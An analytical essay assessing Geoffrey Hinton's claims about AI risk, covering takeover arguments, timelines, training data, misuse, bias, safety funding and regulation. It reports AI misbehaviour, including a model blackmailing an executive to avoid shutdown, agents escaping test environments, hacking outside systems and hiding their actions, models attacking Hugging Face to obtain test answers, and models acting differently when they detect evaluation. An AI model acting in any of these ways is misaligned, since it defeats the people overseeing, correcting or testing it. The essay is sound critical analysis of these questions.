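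*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises a fuller version that he gave the *Atlantic* in September 2026. In his example, people tell an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI concludes that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one sees that they wanted a better world to live in and probably didn't mean for it to kill them. More intelligence removes that danger if the machine cares what people meant, but Hinton thinks a much smarter machine would often "take control away from us because that's the way to get stuff done".

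The best-known objection comes from Yann LeCun, who worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with him. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun (2019) argue that people want to dominate because they descend from social primates, among whom high rank brought advantages. In their view, intelligence only helps an animal get what it already wants, and machines have no such ancestry, so they will not want to rule unless somebody builds that desire into them.

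This is a good answer to films about evil robots, but it doesn't address subgoals, which don't require an inherited drive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is dead. LeCun replied in an online debate in 2019 that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very stupid builders would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. The dispute is then about engineering. LeCun thinks developers can build safeguards that hold, and Hinton's third step is a reason to doubt it.

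In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) gave language models access to the email of an invented company, which revealed that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Hinton described a test of this kind to One Decision, without mentioning that researchers had made up the affair. They had also left the model few alternatives, and it had presumably read many stories about computers that resist being shut down, so it may have been playing a role it knew from them. During 2026, AI agents also escaped from restricted environments, broke into outside systems and tried to hide what they had done. None of them could have held on to power against people determined to take it back. Still, these cases count heavily against the idea that machines will resist people only if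 somebody gives them the urge.

One Decision's host asked Hinton whether people could simply switch off a machine smarter than they are. Hinton called this "the obvious sensible question" and answered that the machine could talk whoever guards the switch out of using it, and might by then be running the data centres the switch is meant to shut down.

### Between four and 19 years

Asked in Stockholm how long people have, Hinton guesses that there is "a 50% chance" of AI smarter than people in "between five and 20 years from now". He then remembers that this was his guess a year ago, and changes it to "between four and 19 years". The correction only subtracts the year that has passed:

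2023 + 5 = 2024 + 4 = 2028

2023 + 20 = 2024 + 19 = 2043

So the range was 2028 to 2043 both times, and a year of progress in AI had not moved it.

It is less clear what the 50 per cent refers to. He may mean that there is a 50 per cent chance of smarter machines arriving within the range. He says it is "just possible" that the wait will be a bit shorter. If that has a 5 per cent chance, the chance of smarter machines by 2043 is 55 per cent, with 45 per cent left for later or never. Yet he also says it is "quite likely" to have happened in 20 years' time, which sounds like more than 55 per cent. Alternatively, he may mean that the chance of their having arrived reaches 50 per cent at some date within the range, perhaps in the mid-2030s. That fits his words better, but he was answering off the cuff and may not have distinguished the two.

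Other forecasters now expect it sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, earlier than the start of Hinton's range. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg's term means a system that can do the mental work people typically can, which is a lower bar than Hinton's.

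Hinton's forecast has changed less than the headlines suggest. *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he thought it plausible that AI would surpass people at almost all intellectual tasks within a decade. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), published in the Danish newspaper B.T. in November, quotes him as having told people "perhaps within 10 years" and as being frightened to hear Paul Christiano speak of the next 18 months, although its headline has the Nobel laureate warning that AI will kill us in three years. The three-year figure also appears to come from Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI who had given the Hinton Lectures that week, since Field reports that he warned there of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

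Ten years from late 2026 is 2036, close to the middle of the Stockholm range. However, Hinton said at the lectures that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. He has clearly become more worried about the timing, but he hasn't given a new range to show by how much.

### "All of his predictions have been wrong"

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked Hinton on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast for estimating a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. "All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang said, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Huang said the estimate had no basis in science. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also called such predictions hurtful because they could scare young people away from college.

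"All" is false, since Hinton's long bet on neural networks succeeded. Huang could have cited Hinton's failed prediction from 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still need plenty of radiologists. But Hinton's estimate about extinction covers decades, so it cannot have been proved wrong yet.

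Hinton replied in the *Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. He added that a few years earlier people had thought AI agents going rogue and communicating with each other was science fiction, "and it's all happened".

The bus example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that 10 per cent is too small to matter, but it doesn't answer Huang, who was asking where the 10 per cent comes from. Hinton had already conceded to CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess". His figures also vary in the press. The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) has him giving a 1 per cent chance that AI "will destroy us", while in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) he speaks of "a significant chance"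 and gives no number. It would be unwise to rely on these figures, and the Stockholm argument doesn't. But Huang, who was selling the chips at the time, had no scientific basis for treating the risk as negligible either.

### The diaries of serial killers

In Stockholm, Hinton suggests a means of control. He says making an AI behave is much like making a child behave. Parents can reward and punish, but they mostly set an example for the child to copy. Companies train chatbots on all the text they can get, including "the diaries of serial killers", which no sensible parent would use to teach a child to read.

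The comparison depends on his claim that these systems will "be like us". By October 2026 he was telling the *Guardian* that "we're creating alien beings", which would make people's experience of bringing up children a less reliable guide.

Experiments support his advice to add good examples, but suggest that removing bad ones, which he also advises, can do harm as well as good. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen, Viégas and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the more abuse it produced at first. But it also represented abusiveness more distinctly, with less overlap between that and other ideas, so the researchers could suppress it more cleanly by adjusting the model's internal activity. After that adjustment, the least abusive models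 were those whose training text was about one tenth 4chan. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney, Reif and colleagues (2023) had found that filtering out toxic text made models produce less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it.

Filtering training data works better when developers also add material. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal, Sam and colleagues (2025) combined filtering with rewritten versions of harmful pages and examples of refusals. This cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from the model from 38.8 per cent to 8.4. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard, Ratnam and colleagues varied what models read about AI. Extra documents about AI systems behaving well cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 per cent to 9, and extra documents about AI misbehaving raised it. Stories about murderous robots may therefore be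 worse training material for a chatbot than a human murderer's writing.

These were small models, and the harder question is whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases much like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. The models did better on the test but no better in separate audits. Training them on a different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, cut their own misbehaviour on the same test to about zero, which is encouraging for Hinton. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

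Poor generalisation is a worse problem in a machine than in a child, because the situation that matters most is one in which the machine could take control and get away with it, and nobody can safely test a machine in that situation. Hinton seems to see the difficulty. At the 2026 lectures he said that getting a system to produce answers people like is not the same as ensuring that it pursues the goals they intended.

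### From the baby to the mother

In Stockholm, Hinton treats a baby's control over its mother only as an exception to the rule that less intelligent beings don't control more intelligent ones. He says that evolution "had to put a lot of work into making that happen", and that the gap in intelligence between mother and baby is small.

A baby and its mother are an odd example of control, because the baby can make her get up at night but can't correct her plans or stop her from carrying them out. She does what it needs because she cares about it. Hinton's later remarks focus more on what a superintelligence would want. In July 2025 he told One Decision that people are like the owner of a cute tiger cub, who had better be sure that it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He said a superintelligence will be able to wipe people out, so "it mustn't want to".

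A month later, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he proposed using the exception as a model for AI. According to Egan's report, he said that trying to keep AI submissive won't work because systems much smarter than people will find ways around it. Developers should instead give AI maternal instincts, he said, so that it cares about people even when it is far more powerful than they are.

If loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, Hinton accepts it and wants to make it survivable. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the matter, and that nobody should have to give up their dignity. LeCun was friendlier, calling the plan a simplified version of his own proposal to build fixed objectives into AI, including empathy and submission to humans. Hinton, however, had just said that submission would fail.

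ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report of Hinton's talk at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, describes the choice as one between an obedient assistant and a mother with a helpless baby. According to EconoTimes, Hinton himself questioned at the same festival whether a protective instinct would last in a system that could rewrite its own code. One reasonable answer is that a mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to it, and a machine that really cared about people would have the same reason not to change that part of itself. But a machine that cared about something else would protect that just as carefully, so developers would have to get the instinct right before the machine took over its own improvement, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

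### The regret, and what Turing wrote

Asked in Stockholm what he could have done differently, Hinton said he wished he had worried about the "existential threat" sooner. He had always thought that superintelligence was a long way off and that the job for now was to make machines more intelligent. He gave One Decision much the same answer. He also said there that he left Google because he was 75 and kept forgetting things when he programmed, and that his wish to speak about the risks affected only the exact timing. He called the story of an honest scientist who had to leave to tell the truth "a myth".

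Hinton regrets not having thought ahead, but he doesn't claim that he could have prevented much. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he guesses that without him AI would have arrived a week or two later. By November 2026 he had gone further, and TechRadar quoted him in the title of *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*.

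He also says in Stockholm that Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, saw the problem in the early 1950s and gave it about one sentence: "of course, when they get smarter than us we're finished". Hinton adds that Turing "doesn't say it like that" but implies it. Hinton is probably thinking of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk in which Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

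Hinton has the date and the length about right, but he added the word "finished" himself. In *Erewhon*, the writer who warns about the machines expects them to rule people with a rod of iron but treat them kindly, because the machines will still need people. Turing returned to the subject the same year in a BBC broadcast, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought the human species would still feel greatly humbled.

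## Misuse of AI, and what Hinton asked governments and companies to do

Hinton spends part of the Stockholm interview on the dangers of how people will use AI, before he turns to machines taking over. He covers two of these dangers briefly. He says AI will replace many jobs and widen the gap between rich and poor, because the people who lose their jobs are not the ones who profit from the higher productivity. He also says fake videos are already corrupting elections. Campaigns certainly use such videos, but there is little evidence that one has changed a national result.

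His other claims are more specific, which makes them easier to check.

### A thirteenfold rise in phishing

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people's passwords or money. Hinton said in December 2024 that phishing attacks "went up 1,200%" in the previous year (presumably 2023), probably largely because of language models. He gave no source. The closest match is from SlashNext (2023), a company that sells protection against phishing, which announced that malicious phishing messages had risen by 1,265 per cent since the last quarter of 2022. ChatGPT came out in that quarter, and SlashNext's chief executive said the timing was "not a coincidence".

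SlashNext counted the malicious messages its own systems detected, an average of 31,000 a day. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext didn't disclose how many messages it had examined to find them. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise came from more crime and how much from SlashNext scanning more mail.

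The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, found a much smaller rise. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024) recorded 4.99 million attacks in 2023, about 6 per cent more than the 4.7 million in 2022. APWG counts phishing websites, so sending ten times as many emails linking to the same site does not raise its total. But if phishing had grown thirteenfold everywhere, some of the growth should have shown up in the number of sites. Instead, the count peaked in early 2023 and then fell, partly because the company Freenom stopped giving away free web addresses. APWG found that the monthly number was stable from June 2023 to March 2024.

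So Hinton was probably repeating one vendor's count as if it covered the world. His point that language models make phishing more effective doesn't depend on the number of attacks. Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues tested it in 2024 by sending emails to 101 volunteers. When an AI had researched and written the message, 54 per cent of recipients clicked, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary spam. An AI can do that work for thousands of victims very cheaply.

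Alarming percentages are still common. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports a 1,380 per cent increase in "device-code" phishing, which tricks people into approving a criminal's device on a genuine login page. That figure also comes from a security firm and covers a single technique. More importantly, the article reports that criminals now automate whole attacks, not just the emails.

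### One crazy person

Hinton says AI makes it much more efficient to design "things like Covid" and that doing so will soon be relatively easy, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". But someone also has to make the virus, which takes practical skill, and the best experiment so far tested that step.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory, without teaching them the methods. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading language models of summer 2025 with the safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five without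 it.

The AI may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. The people with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a pooled estimate put their success at a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like by watching somebody handle them. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to rate its help lower, while the people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

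Language models help novices much more when the task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to them raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology and software. One older model also wrote and ran a protocol that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA, and a robot can do some of the lab work that otherwise takes practice. These results support Hinton's claims about design more than his claims about a lone attacker.

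A trial with beginners can't measure whether AI helps experts. An expert already has the manual skills and can often tell when a model is wrong, so advice that misleads a beginner may still save an expert weeks. Helping beginners increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, while helping experts increases what a few capable people could achieve.

Anthropic has a threshold for each danger. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to make a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as past the lower threshold, as a precaution, but short of the higher one.

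The biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Reviewers found tenfold or larger errors of scale, and doses that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others left them in their plans. In a peaceful exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered fungus. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

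Ratings like these are rough. Of three chemistry experts, two rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it zero. But Anthropic had already written in June that the previous version, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

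The evidence therefore suggests that the risk of misuse comes more from trained people with money than from Hinton's one crazy person. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models used in the laboratory trial are more than a year old.

### Publishing the weights

Hinton says that misuse "gets much easier if you release the weights of a large model", and that people who do so are "crazy". His reason is that others can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Training a large model from scratch costs many millions of dollars, and publishing the weights spares others that expense. Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200.

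A company that keeps its weights private has other defences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold in two forms. The public gets Fable, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. This works because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls, so the company can block a request or ban a user, whereas nobody can recall weights once they are on the internet.

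Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the best-known case for open weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He argued that open models should be safer because far more people can examine them, and that a few companies should not control such powerful technology. He thought small groups of criminals would have the same models as everybody else, but governments and large companies could keep them in check by running those models on far more computing power. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Nvidia and other large technology firms urged American policymakers in July 2026 not to ban open models. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that such models run on, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

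An incident the same month helped their case. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to analyse an attack on its systems, the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models blocked the work. According to Information Age, Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to contain the attackers. The attackers were AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI.

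This argument is good for cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a hole can close it, but much weaker for biology. A health ministry with a thousand times an attacker's computing power still can't quickly immunize everyone. However, "crazy" was too strong for the models that companies were publishing in December 2024. The novices in the laboratory trial had stronger models, with the filters off, and still mostly failed.

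By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so an American ban would not keep them from anyone determined to get one. Some developers now consider only how much a release adds to what is already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes a small trial of whether Beam gave novices more help than the Chinese model Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. It concludes that neither model offers material help, but the evidence is too limited to support so broad a conclusion, because there were few participants, one result was an extreme outlier and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. This comparison also has a deeper flaw, because every release raises the baseline for the next one. A series of models could each add little enough to pass the test but together add a great deal.

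### The Volkswagen effect

Hinton worries less than others about biased AI. He gives the example of a model that decides on parole. If it is trained on old records in which white prisoners got parole and black prisoners didn't, it will do the same. But "you can freeze the weights and you can measure the discrimination", he says, whereas people behave differently when they realise they are being measured. He calls this the Volkswagen effect, after the diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and cut exhaust fumes only during them. He says developers should aim for systems that are much less biased than the ones they replace, but needn't make them perfect.

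Freezing a model's weights does make its bias easier to measure, because an auditor can give it a thousand prisoners' files, change only the race in each, and run them all again. A parole board would soon notice if it were tested this way, but researchers can measure people's bias without telling them. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented CVs and found that white-sounding names got about 50 per cent more replies than black-sounding ones.

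Agreeing on what to measure is also harder than Hinton suggests. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were broadly right, and mathematicians then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be fair in both ways.

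The larger difficulty is that language models can show the Volkswagen effect themselves. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe". Hinton has since applied his phrase to AI too, saying on the podcast *StarTalk* that a system that suspects a test may act less capable than it is.

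Freezing a model's weights doesn't prevent this, since the software in the Volkswagens was fixed too. Researchers caught the company by measuring emissions on the road. Karvonen and Marks took a similar approach to bias in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). Models that had treated job applicants evenly in simple tests stopped doing so when the researchers added realistic details, such as a real company's name and a description of its culture. Interview recommendation rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, usually in favour of black and female candidates. The researchers reduced the gap to below 2.5 per cent by adjusting the models' internal activity, a method that can't be used on human decision-makers such as parole boards.

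Hinton's claim holds up well for a simple program that turns a prisoner's record into a score, because such a program cannot recognize a test. He is right that developers have better tools for examining chatbots than for examining people, but developers also need to look at how chatbots behave in ordinary use.

### What lay behind the "back burner"

In the call, Smith asked Hinton what would ease fears about AI. Hinton had no full answer, but said governments can make the big companies devote "a lot more of their resources" to safety research, so that a firm like OpenAI can't put it "on the back burner".

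Hinton may have been thinking of OpenAI, whose history fits his point. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, led it with Jan Leike, and OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

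The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the team's share of it would be:

20% × 1/10 = 2%

At a press conference on the day of the call, Hinton said Sam Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits", according to *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud* (Hetzner, 2024). Nine days earlier, California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm.

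Hinton gave Smith no figure for "a lot more", but in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues had asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Three weeks before the call, Hinton had also backed an appeal for global safety funds, to be financed by governments, philanthropists and companies (Fortune, 2024).

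Competition is the reason to require safety research by law. A company that moves a third of its researchers to safety may fall behind one that doesn't, and a law would bind both. But a required share would be hard to police. Teaching a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, so a company could meet much of its quota by relabeling work it was already doing.

### What governments have done since

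No major law includes Hinton's proposal. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Companies that follow a voluntary code for complying with the Act are expected to give their risk managers appropriate staff, money and computing power. This is the closest provision to Hinton's request, but it doesn't specify amounts.

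The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is legally weaker. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

These measures have changed what companies write down. Anthropic, for instance, has a compliance framework for California's law and the European code. It is less clear whether they have changed the companies' priorities. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, found that even the companies with the best safety practices were retreating from earlier commitments. That same month, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that these models may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required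 it to pause their development.

### Asilomar and the letter of October 2026

Smith asked Hinton whether AI researchers could follow the example of the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Scientists had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that a harmless bacterium might escape from the laboratory carrying a gene for a toxin or a tumour. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did.

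About 140 people then met at Asilomar and agreed to resume the experiments under rules that required stronger containment for more dangerous work. Containment meant sealed rooms, careful procedures, and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists ruled out some experiments for the time being. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the principles into guidelines that anyone it funded had to follow.

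Hinton told Smith that this was "a good model to look at", and was impressed that the scientists had reached agreement. He expects AI to be a lot harder because it has many more practical uses than the cloning techniques the biologists wanted to control. He didn't mention that there was hardly a biotechnology industry to object in 1975, or that one public agency paid for much of the research. The biologists also made their task easier by leaving biological weapons off the agenda. They agreed on how to prevent accidents, whereas Hinton's short-term worries are mostly about people who mean harm. AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in 2017 and endorsed 23 non-binding principles.

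*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) is closer to the original. Its 420 signatories, from 34 countries, included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In response to cases like the Hugging Face attack, it asks organisations that build or test models capable of hacking to keep them disconnected from the internet at first. An international body would then work out when developers can safely allow more access and keep a record of containment failures, which would eventually become public. Like the biologists, the signatories want containment to start strict and loosen as knowledge improves.

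The letter also avoids a dispute that might have divided its signatories. It says the escapes can be blamed on either models with the wrong goals or careless security, and recommends work on both. Yann LeCun, who blames engineering failures, still did not sign. A few days before the letter came out, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

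Its main weakness is that most of the signatories of 2026 work at universities, while the models they want to disconnect belong to companies. The biologists of 1974 could halt the dangerous experiments because they were running them themselves.
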